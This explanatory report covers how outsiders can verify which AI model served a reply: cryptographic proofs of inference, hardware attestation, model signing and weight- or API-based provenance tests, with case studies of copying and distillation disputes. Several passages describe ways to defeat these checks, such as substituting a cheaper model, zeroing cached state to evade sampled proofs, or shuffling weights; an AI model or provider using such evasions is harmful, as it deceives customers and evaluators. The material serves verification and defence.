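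Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists other limits from Anthropic's technical report. The prompt and reply together cannot exceed 1,024 tokens, much shorter than many real conversations. The model has to be a mixture of experts, and its architecture is visible to the verifier. The time a proof takes to generate might leak information about the weights, a risk the team left for later. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and, according to Ticong, has announced no plans to use it in commercial Claude services.

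### Why ordinary replies do not match

The team also scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software against the integer model. The integer model ranked the possible next tokens at each position, given the text before it. None of the replies matched the top-ranked token at every position.

Outputs can differ even when nobody has substituted a model. Converting a model to 4-bit weights and integer arithmetic changes its scores slightly, which can change the top-ranked token when two are nearly tied. Solberg reports that FlashProve's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If each token in a 100-token reply had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the chance of a complete match would be 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about one in 1,100. A model is probably more predictable on its own replies than on Wikipedia, but a long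 reply still has many positions where a mismatch could occur. Services also usually draw tokens at random, and FlashProve does not check that step.

A developer that serves its model in the ordinary way therefore cannot prove its replies under the strict rule. It could use the looser rule, which accepts tokens that the integer model did not rank first if they stay within set limits. Ticong warns that passing this test does not establish how the text was generated. A developer could generate a reply with a cheaper model, then run the text through the committed model and pass if the scores were good enough.

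The other solution is to serve the integer model itself.

### Sable and its rivals

Solberg's system, Sable, takes the second approach. It fully defines an integer version of an open model, including every rounding step, and the server runs exactly that version. The proof covers the whole reply, including where the model stopped. With FlashProve, by contrast, a provider could cut a reply short and the proof would still be valid for the shorter text. Sable's proof also covers the random choice of tokens, which depends on a seed derived partly from a number the customer supplies.

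Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 to produce a proof for 4,096 tokens processed by Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. That is about 44 tokens per second. Solberg puts the cost of the proof at 6.4 cents. Sable can handle up to 16,384 tokens, 16 times FlashProve's limit.

Part of its speed comes from doing arithmetic modulo a fairly small prime, about 2.1 billion. A total that went past the prime would wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. A dishonest prover could then pass off a wrong total as the right one, so Solberg derives a bound for every sum in the model to show that none can get that large.

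Serving the integer model is practical. With one request at a time, Sable's serving software generated 27.5 tokens per second, against 25.3 for a common 8-bit version of the same model. With 32 requests at once, it ran at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed. The integer model is slightly worse than the original, scoring 81.8% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 83.2%. Its most likely next token also differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in Wikipedia text. If A adopted this approach, its evaluator would have to test the integer version, because results for the original would describe a different model.

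Sable's main weakness for A is that its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals some values that depend on the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover the weights. The proofs are also large, between 106 and 477 MiB. He recommends the present version for auditors of open models, who have no weights to protect and can handle the large downloads.

Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026, says it has made zero-knowledge proofs practical for language models. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company calls its benchmarks alpha results from a single H100, and its system currently handles at most 16,000 tokens. Infobae reports a speed of 53 to 77 tokens per second and notes that the company has not published its code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement or examine how well the system hides the weights.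 Infobae also reports Anthropic's comparison with VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, or about 51 seconds per token.

| System | Reported speed | Keeps weights secret? | Public code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 110 tokens/s (Llama 4 Maverick) | Yes, but not the architecture | Yes |
| Sable | 44 tokens/s (Qwen2.5-32B) | No | Yes |
| Attestable | 53 to 77 tokens/s | Yes, according to the company | No |
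| VerInf | 0.02 tokens/s (Llama 4 Maverick) | – | – |
| FlashProve-Next | 450 seconds for one sampled proof (Qwen3-0.6B) | Intended, with part of the argument unfinished | Yes |

The speeds are not directly comparable because the models and GPUs differ. FlashProve looks two and a half times as fast as Sable, but each token of Maverick uses half as many weights as a token of Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg finds that FlashProve and Sable take about the same time per weight used.

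### Proving parts of an ordinary run

FlashProve-Next, by independent researcher Liang Song, leaves the floating-point serving software unchanged. While the model runs, the software records the numbers that pass between blocks of the computation. Afterwards, the prover commits to this record and proves only a random sample of the blocks. Each check starts from that block's recorded inputs, so rounding differences cannot build up across layers. Song checked about 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic from five models and found no false rejections.

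If a share σ of the computation is wrong and the prover has to prove k random blocks, the chance of catching the error is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.5 and k = 10, that is 99.9%. But FlashProve-Next needs many more samples, because the prover generates its own random numbers by hashing and could keep trying until the selection missed the wrong blocks. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With 105 samples, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5¹⁰⁵, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. The system samples three separate groups this way, for a total of 315 samples.

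With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation and would be caught. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and costs about 6.6 times as much.

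A provider could also use a known cheat, setting the model's internal record of the earlier text to zero partway through the layers. The remaining steps would then be consistent with one another. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the work of processing that text, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. He doesn't design the system to protect against this because he reasons that nobody would do it except to defeat these particular checks. That may be reasonable for a reseller cutting costs, but A and B are well-funded rivals whose engineers could build such an attack.

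### Proving a sample of replies

A developer could also prove some replies in full and leave the rest unproven. If it has to prove each reply with probability q, and m replies came from the wrong model, the chance that at least one of them is selected is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

For q = 1% and m = 500, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

| Substituted replies | Chance of catching one if A proves 1% | Chance if A proves 0.1% |
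|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

The formula does not include the total number of replies, so five hundred substituted replies are as easy to catch among a billion as among ten thousand, although A has to produce far more proofs for the billion.

FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as prompt processing, so proving 1% of requests would add 72 to 94% to the GPU time spent on prompt processing. Proving 0.1% would add less than 10% and still catch large-scale model substitution, but it would be unlikely to catch an attacker who altered a few dozen replies to one important customer.

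The calculation holds only if A cannot know in advance which replies it will have to prove. The simplest safeguard is to draw the sample after the replies are final. A could put each day's prompts and replies in a Merkle tree and publish the root, and then B or a public lottery could choose the sample. Customers would also need to check that the replies they received are in the tree, since otherwise A could commit to a different set. A missing proof has to count as a failed check, because A would never volunteer evidence that it had substituted another model.

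The sampled replies must also be checked under a rule that substituted replies would fail. Under FlashProve's looser rule, A could answer everyone with a cheap model whose text usually scored well enough to pass, and save money on the 99% of replies it never had to prove. Under the strict rule, with A serving the integer model, a single failure would be strong evidence of substitution or a serious fault. B would not need the thousands of queries that black-box tests require when only a tenth of requests go to another model.

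### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the weights behind a particular commitment produced the tokens it covers, but not that an evaluator tested those weights. If a customer gets the commitment from the developer's website, the developer could have published one for a cheaper model, and every proof would still pass. Ticong therefore advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity.

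An evaluator could fill that role without seeing the weights. During the test, A would attach proofs to its replies, and the evaluator would publish the commitment in its report. If B's customers later received proofs that matched that commitment, they would know the same weights had produced both sets of replies. A shared registry, discussed in a later section, could distribute such commitments.

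A verifier needs the full prompt that the model received to check a FlashProve proof, so a service that adds secret instructions to a customer's message would have to reveal them. FlashProve-Next avoids this by including the hidden instructions in the commitment. Customers could then check that the instructions had not changed without seeing them. Neither approach proves that a search tool returned accurate information. Song also excludes text from other models, such as the summaries of reasoning that some services display, unless those models have commitments of their own.

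A proof of inference also doesn't show how the weights were produced. That would take a proof of training, which the section on access to the developer covers. If someone planted a hidden flaw in A's model during training, every reply would still come with a valid proof. Confidence that the model is safe depends on what the evaluator tested and how well.

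## What does a hardware attestation establish, and who must be trusted?

With hardware attestation, the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip and everyone who can physically reach the machine. Attestation slows a well-configured server by a few percent. FlashProve's proofs require no trust in the machine that produced them, but they take about 72 times the GPU time of running the model.

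Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, whose memory the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read or change. The processor can also sign a report containing hashes, called measurements, of the software inside the environment. The wider practice is called confidential computing because companies mostly buy it to keep their data secret from the cloud provider that processes it.

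### One attestation, step by step

Suppose A stores its weights in encrypted form with a cloud provider and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. The key server should release the key only to a genuine chip running approved software. Combining the account of Nvidia's GPUs in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) with the design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the exchange runs roughly as follows:

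1. At the factory, the chip maker fuses a unique private key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. This is called measured boot.
3. The key server sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
4. The machine returns a signed report with its measurements, the random number and a public key it has just generated.
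5. The key server follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the chip maker's root key, which it already trusts.
6. It compares the measurements with its reference values.
7. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with the machine's new public key and sends it over.

Measured boot works because the machine adds each measurement to a running total that software cannot reset:

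new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

If an intruder replaces the second program that runs at startup, the total is wrong from that point on. No later program can correct it, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash. The random number in step 3 prevents someone from recording a valid report in January and replaying it in June from a machine running other software.

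On an Nvidia GPU, step 5 involves five certificates, and the verifier checks with an online Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked. A server for a large model also has an ordinary processor that handles the same secrets, so that processor needs its own report. Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a setup in which the verifier releases the secret only after examining evidence from both.

### From the software to the weights

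The startup measurements cover programs, but the weights are usually loaded later, so the report does not yet identify a model. The serving program can identify it by hashing the weights as it loads them. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the serving program hashes the weights once at startup and signs the hash together with the verifier's random number. Another signed record links that hash to the prompt, the hidden instructions and the reply.

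A serving program could be written to report any hash, so the verifier needs to know what the program does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) sketches a system in which the weights are secret but the serving program is open source. The verifier compiles the program, hashes it and checks that the hash appears in the attestation report. If the program were secret too, the verifier would learn only that "something with this digest" was running.

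A compiled program may differ from its source code, so reading the source is not enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the model's owner compiles the code, customers can't rule out that the owner added a function that leaks their data. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file.

A hash can link an evaluation to a deployment. For example, in June, a test program inside a trusted execution environment loads A's weights, computes their hash *h*, runs a benchmark and signs a report that the weights with hash *h* scored 90%. In July, A's production server signs a report that it has loaded weights with hash *h*. B can then compare the two hashes without seeing the weights. The protocol in *Attestable Audits* (2025) builds this comparison into the server, which will not run a model whose hash differs from the audited model's.

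Rounding the weights changes their hash, so the same protocol rounds them inside the protected environment and produces a signed statement linking the hashes of the original and rounded weights. An auditor can then test the rounded copy, which takes less compute to run, while the developer deploys the original. The statement proves that the copy was made from the original, but not that both models give the same output for every prompt.

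Imamura also points out that a developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, and every published report would still be valid. B should therefore specify the tests in advance. Imamura's prototype ran a security scanner on Python code, and the version for language models is still only a design.

Each report also covers only the machine that signed it. If A has 10,000 servers, it could attest the one B asks about and run something else on the rest. To prevent this, each customer's software has to request a report from the server it connects to and encrypt the prompt with the public key in that report, so that no other server can read it. The attested program could still pass the prompt to another model, which is another reason to inspect its code.

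### Who can check the existing systems

Nvidia has built confidential computing into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. It says its attestation suite includes separate services that verify GPUs, supply reference values and report revoked certificates. Other companies' verifiers may depend on these services. Intel's service, for example, checks the evidence from Intel's processors itself but forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia, so its customers still rely on Nvidia to verify the GPU. It returns no result if Nvidia's service is down.

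The model's owner often runs the verifier. In Nvidia's reference design for running a proprietary model on a customer's hardware, the model provider manages the verifier, the reference values and the key release, or hires someone to do so. This protects the weights from the customer, but it doesn't by itself give the customer an independent way to check which model arrived.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) describes a design in which a small program called a loader decrypts the weights and prompts and passes them to the AI chips. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed and a secure internal server has signed. Most of the serving software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often without putting the weights and prompts at risk.

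The final check happens at a key server, which releases keys only to a loader that has passed attestation. Anthropic was exploring whether outside parties could validate the loader's code and run their own key servers. That would help B a lot, because an outsider could then withhold the keys from a machine that failed the check. Without outside parties, the design mainly lets Anthropic check its own machines. Anthropic called the work early research and said it was too soon to predict what products would come of it.

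A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice for managing the keys, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. A key service that runs inside the trusted execution environment removes that risk but is harder to build.

**Google** runs Private AI Compute, which lets phones use Gemini models in the cloud while keeping the user's data hidden from Google. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that an internal Google service checks each server against internal reference values and gives a secret key to those that pass. The user's device communicates only with servers that can show they hold such a key.

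Outsiders get less evidence. Google publishes hashes of the server programs in a public ledger and had the security firm NCC Group review the system. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, including the public summary (NCC Group, 2025). In November 2025, Google said a future release would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. The ledger lists programs, so a user who checked it would not learn which Gemini weights had produced a reply.

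Apple offers a comparable service, Private Cloud Compute, and eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* describes Google's system as following Apple's approach. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, gives a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. The post notes that developers would also benefit, because a thief would have to break the same protections to steal the model weights.

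| System | Who checks the machine | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia confidential computing | Whoever runs the verifier, with Nvidia's certificates and reference values | The same evidence, if the operator shares it |
| Anthropic's 2025 design | A key server | Nothing yet; outside key servers under exploration |
| Google's Private AI Compute | An internal Google service | Hashes of the programs and a summary of the outside review |

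### Signed files and a proposed chain

Attestation can show that a server loaded the file with hash *h*, but the verifier also needs to know whose model it is. Model signing establishes this for downloadable models. In April 2025, Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, working through an open-source foundation, released the first stable version of a library for signing models.

The library supports Sigstore, a set of tools that lets developers sign models without having to guard a private key for years. The signer proves its identity through an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, signs the model, and records the signature in a public log. Developers can check the log for signatures that someone else made in their name. The log also makes it hard to give one user a different file from everyone else without leaving a trace.

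Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model in its public catalogue, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. The coalition's guidance, approved in September 2025, recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. It also recommends checking the signature just before loading the model. An attested server could run this check for API customers.

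Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records that would run from the training data through the model file to each reply:

1. The training data record contains the root of a Merkle tree built from all the documents.
2. The weights record contains a hash of the weights.
3. An optional record links a rounded version to the original weights.
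4. The deployment record names the key that will sign replies and can include a hardware attestation.
5. The reply record contains hashes of the prompt, the reply and the weights, along with the time.

Every record after the first includes the hash of an earlier one, so an auditor could start from a single model reply and work back to the training data. If a developer altered an old record, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the later record.

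As with any signed claim, a record that was false from the start would still pass verification. The developer fills in the field in the training data record stating that all documents are licensed. The weights record points to a data record, but no signature can show that training used that data. If A's staff could get at the signing key, they could sign text from any model, so the reply record's link to the model depends on the hardware attestation in the fourth record.

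The proposal is a single author's Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, was intended for the standards track and was set to expire on 2 October 2026. Sharif wrote that no production system yet signed each reply in a way that tied it to a model version and its training data.

### What the verifier has to trust

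A verifier that accepts a hardware attestation relies on all of the following:

- **The chip's design.** If the isolation has a flaw, other software on the machine may be able to read or alter what is inside. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a series of such flaws in SGX, an older Intel technology. Some of the cryptography is also built into the hardware, so if a method becomes unsafe, the owner may have to replace the chip.
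- **The chip maker's keys.** Anyone who obtained the root key could certify a fake chip, and its reports would look genuine.
- **The firmware and other measured software.** A matching hash shows that the expected program is running, including any mistakes in it.
- **The physical site.** Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated such protections.

Chip makers can respond to some failures by releasing new firmware and revoking certificates for the old version, but only after someone has found the problem. Reports signed under the old version then fail verification, and Imamura notes that the developer would have to repeat the evaluation on an updated machine to get a new report.

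How much these assumptions matter depends on who has physical access to the machines. A hospital that sends records to a cloud provider is trusting a company that has this access, but the provider has little to gain from attacking its own hardware and would lose customers if they found out. The attestation protects the hospital against more likely threats, such as a curious employee or an intruder who has broken in over the network.

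When rival states verify each other's claims, the state under suspicion may own the data centre. It could have specialists, months of undisturbed access and a strong reason to forge an attestation that hides a breach. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside a data centre are probably insufficient on their own when a state-level adversary controls it. It recommends adding enclosures that block or at least record physical attacks, and taking measurements from outside the machines. Ansari likewise argues for making tampering detectable, as nuclear inspections do, because nobody can make a chip tamper-proof.

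Having to trust the chip maker is also a problem for states. Nvidia is an American company, so a Chinese verifier would have to believe that neither Nvidia nor the US government would misuse the root key. A later section covers who decides which keys are trusted.

A and B fall between the hospital and the rival states. Each has the skill to attack its own machines and some reason to do so. Imamura suggests that a neutral third party host the evaluation, and considers cloud providers natural candidates because their data centres are tightly guarded. But some cloud providers are hard to call neutral. Google, for example, rents out computers and also competes with other frontier developers. If A and B each want an attestation from the other, their measurements can become circular, as the section on mutual verification explains.

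### Speed and size

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on one machine with eight Nvidia B200s. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and off and changed nothing else. Both work for the company Confidential.ai, and they tested only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

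| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Replies from one GPU, tuned software | under 1% |
| Replies from one GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Replies from a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, replies of only 256 tokens | about 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

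The delays come from encrypting what passes between chips, and the GPUs' arithmetic is not slowed. For example, each command from the main processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software issued about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added about 2,220 microseconds (185 × 12) to a step that had taken about 4,500. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and training produces a lot of it.

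Model size is a tighter limit. Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the eight together have 1,464 GB. A model with a trillion weights fits if each weight takes one byte, leaving 464 GB for the working data of requests in progress. At two bytes per weight, it needs 2,000 GB and does not fit. The largest models in mid-2025 had up to a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Even at half a byte each, three trillion weights would take 1,500 GB, which is more than the eight B200s have.

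A larger model has to be spread over several machines, whose GPUs can normally send data directly to each other over the network. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential computing blocks this route, so the data has to pass through the main processors at both ends over a much slower encrypted channel. They did not measure the resulting slowdown. A new hardware standard could restore the direct route, but their equipment did not yet support it.

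In April 2026, Ansari rated attestation of AI workloads for regulators and treaties as still needing research, partly because the available systems could not protect several GPUs working together. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid made progress on this by protecting eight GPUs working together. Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs, and a later section considers what hardware certificates could show about a run of that size.

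## How can anyone tell whether one developer's model was built from another's?

A hardware attestation can show that developer B's servers loaded weights with hash *h*, but not whether B trained those weights itself or started from developer A's. Comparing hashes doesn't help, because any further training changes the hash. Researchers instead look for statistical traces that survive further training. These tests are strongest when the tester has both sets of weights.

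### Why two models may be alike

If developer B's model resembles developer A's, B may have taken A's weights and trained them further, which is called fine-tuning. B may instead have distilled A's model by training its own model on the replies A's model gave. Or B may have used nothing of A's, and the models are alike because both developers trained similar designs on much the same public text.

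Fine-tuning is legitimate if the licence allows it, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. An accuser therefore has to show what B did, not just that the models are alike.

### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether two models started from separate sets of random numbers. Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers, so the order of the units in a layer (small components that each compute one number) is arbitrary. A unit that learns to respond to dates could as easily be number 3 as number 3,000. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't change their order.

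For each layer, the test works roughly like this:

1. Pair every unit in A's model with a similar unit in B's, using each unit once.
2. Check how far the pairs follow the original order, with unit 1 matching unit 1, unit 2 matching unit 2, and so on.
3. Calculate a p-value, the chance that independent models would agree at least this well.

With four units per layer, the units of independent models would line up perfectly by chance 1 time in 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). With 20 units, the chance is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, and real layers have thousands. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

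Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share one architecture, and the test identified all 69 related pairs. The table shows four comparisons with Llama 2 7B. In the last column, a number closer to zero means that the two models' predictions differ more.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | True relation | p-value from weights | Difference in predictions (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
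| Llama 7B (first version) | Independent | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| CodeLlama | Fine-tuned from Llama 2 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.62 |
| Llemma | Fine-tuned from CodeLlama | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.24 |

Comparing only predictions would have made the two independent models look more closely related than the two real descendants. Comparing weights gave the right result even for Llemma, which had 750 billion tokens of further training after Llama 2. It also raised no false alarm when the team trained two models on the same dataset from different random starts, with p-values staying between 0.64 and 0.82.

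A distilled model starts from its own random weights, so this test classifies it as independent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes another weight-based score that likewise separates fine-tuned, pruned and rounded copies from distilled models. A finding of independence can therefore rule out that B was built from A's weights, but not that B was trained on A's replies.

B could also defeat the simple test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which leaves the model's replies unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' second test is designed to work despite this shuffling. Many models compute each unit from two sets of weights, and shuffling one set without the other would break the model. The test matches the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no proven false-alarm rate, but its results on 141 pairs of independent models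 looked like valid p-values. It still identified a descendant of Llama 2 after the team replaced one of the layers it examines with a version retrained from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when cutting that model down to make Llama 3.2-3B.

Neither test shows who copied whom, or whether both models descend from a third. To determine direction, *Witness Overlap* (2026) compares the models in a whole family. The changes that lead from a parent to its different descendants point in nearly unrelated directions. The changes that lead from one descendant to the parent and to a sibling are more alike, because both include undoing that descendant's own training. If the two descendants had changed by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the changes measured from one of them would have a cosine similarity of about 0.71,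 where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

### Testing through an API

When B keeps its weights secret, A can only investigate by querying B's model. B presents the model as its own, and A wants to know whether it was built from A's. The black-box tests described earlier instead check whether an endpoint serves the model its provider advertises.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) describes a test based on the order in which A's model was trained on its data. Language models retain recent training text slightly better than older text. A takes passages from its training data and measures the probability B's model assigns to each one. If B's model descends from A's, passages from late in A's training will tend to get higher probabilities. Because A shuffled its data at random, the probabilities from an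 independently trained model can match A's order only by chance, even if B used exactly the same documents.

The correlations are small, between about 0.001 and 0.1. To reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸, A needs roughly (5.6 ÷ correlation)² passages, which is about 3,100 at a correlation of 0.1 and 31 million at 0.001.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo families, and the test gave p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The results also suggested that the makers of one Pythia model had trained it on a different version of the data than they documented. The team estimated that testing GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices.

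Only A can run this test, because only A knows the order of its data. An outsider checking the result would need at least part of that order, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that A disclose it for a subset such as Wikipedia articles. A should also have published a commitment to the order before B released its model. Otherwise A could sort the passages by the scores B's model gave them and claim to have trained in that order. The experiments covered models that share weights with the original, so they do not establish whether the test would detect distillation.

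The team also tried to trace text, such as posts from a suspected bot, when A cannot query its source. Counting phrases that match A's training data required several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another method needed only a few hundred, but A would have to repeat the last part of its training several times with the data in a different order.

An approach that takes fewer resources is to count how often two models give the same output, but similar training data can make the result misleading. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied one such method to Pythia-1.4b. Its similarity was 0.798 to an independent model trained on nearly the same data, but only 0.771 to one of its fine-tuned descendants. Using this method, one would have concluded that the independent pair was related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

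*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious method that returns a list of possible ancestors. The list is designed to have at least a chosen probability of including every true relative. If A's model were among the candidates but not on the list, that would support B's denial.

### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that the Korean company Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required models trained from scratch. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry's criteria were that a model's initial weights be random and its training fully traceable.

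Ko found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers inside each layer. But these weights are nearly all positive, and two lists of positive numbers tend to score high. For example, (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, even though one list rises where the other falls. Subtracting the average, 0.5, from every number lowers the similarity to −1, the lowest possible score.

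Sionic AI later made this correction itself in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. These are its figures for the layer where each pair was most similar:

| Compared with GLM-4.5-Air | Raw similarity | After subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 100B | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE (independent) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 (fine-tuned from GLM) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Solar Open looks like the independent model and nothing like the fine-tuned one. Sionic AI adds that LayerNorm weights are too small a part of a model to show on their own whether it was built from another.

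Upstage replied the day after the accusation. Digital Today reports that its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government and livestreamed the event to the public. Kim also answered a claim that Upstage had reused GLM's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The two vocabularies shared about 80,000 entries, or 41% of Solar Open's, whereas tokenizers from one family usually share more than 70%. Upstage had used some public code for running the model and corrected its licence notice, but using that code doesn't show that it reused another model's weights.

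Ko apologised by 3 January. In the statement quoted in VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, Ko accepted that similar layer values alone could not establish that the models shared weights.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 4 July 2025, an anonymous account called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Its paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), argued that Huawei had "upcycled" the smaller model. Upcycling means initializing a mixture-of-experts model with the weights of an ordinary one.

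HonestAGI measured how much the attention weights varied in each layer of both models and compared the resulting curves. *modelDNA* (2026), a later paper on tracing models' ancestry, gives the correlation as 0.927, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Zhang (2025) reports a second piece of evidence, a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team.

Huawei's research lab denied the accusation the next day. It said the model was not based on further training of another manufacturer's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). Yicai Global reported the lab as saying that its developers had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Use of open-source code would explain the copyright notice but not the correlation.

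The correlation suggests that one model was built from the other, but it doesn't show how likely a correlation that strong would be between unrelated models. HonestAGI called a coincidence extremely unlikely without a calculation like Zhu and colleagues', which uses the randomness of the starting weights to work out the probability. Someone then deleted the analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives. According to *modelDNA*, no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

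A weak threshold produces more false matches as people check more models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts about 2.9 million repositories. *modelDNA* notes that naming a model's parent there is optional and that nobody verifies the answer. If someone compared one new model with all 2.9 million, a test that wrongly flagged one independent pair in 10,000 would produce about 290 false matches. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make, worse than missing a real copy.

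### Cursor's Composer and Moonshot's Kimi

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without naming a base model. Reports soon followed that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed this on 20 March and said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger calling the failure to name the base model "a miss".

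Both companies agreed on the facts, so nobody needed a statistical test. They also agreed that Cursor had done a lot of its own training. A Cursor employee attributed only about a quarter of the pre-training to the base model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Composer 2 is still descended from Kimi, and customers who care about a model's origin would want to know that.

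### Anthropic's distillation claims

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges, broken down as follows:

| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata traced to specific researchers |
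| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily produce. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

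This evidence concerns who collected Claude's replies and includes no test of the accused developers' models. Anthropic also gives reasons to think the developers wanted the replies as training data. For example, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But outsiders would need Anthropic's account records to check who sent the requests, and the developers' training records to check how they used the replies. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

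Anthropic responded by tightening its account checks and sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. A developer can take these steps without proving its case to the public.

### Statistics or training records?

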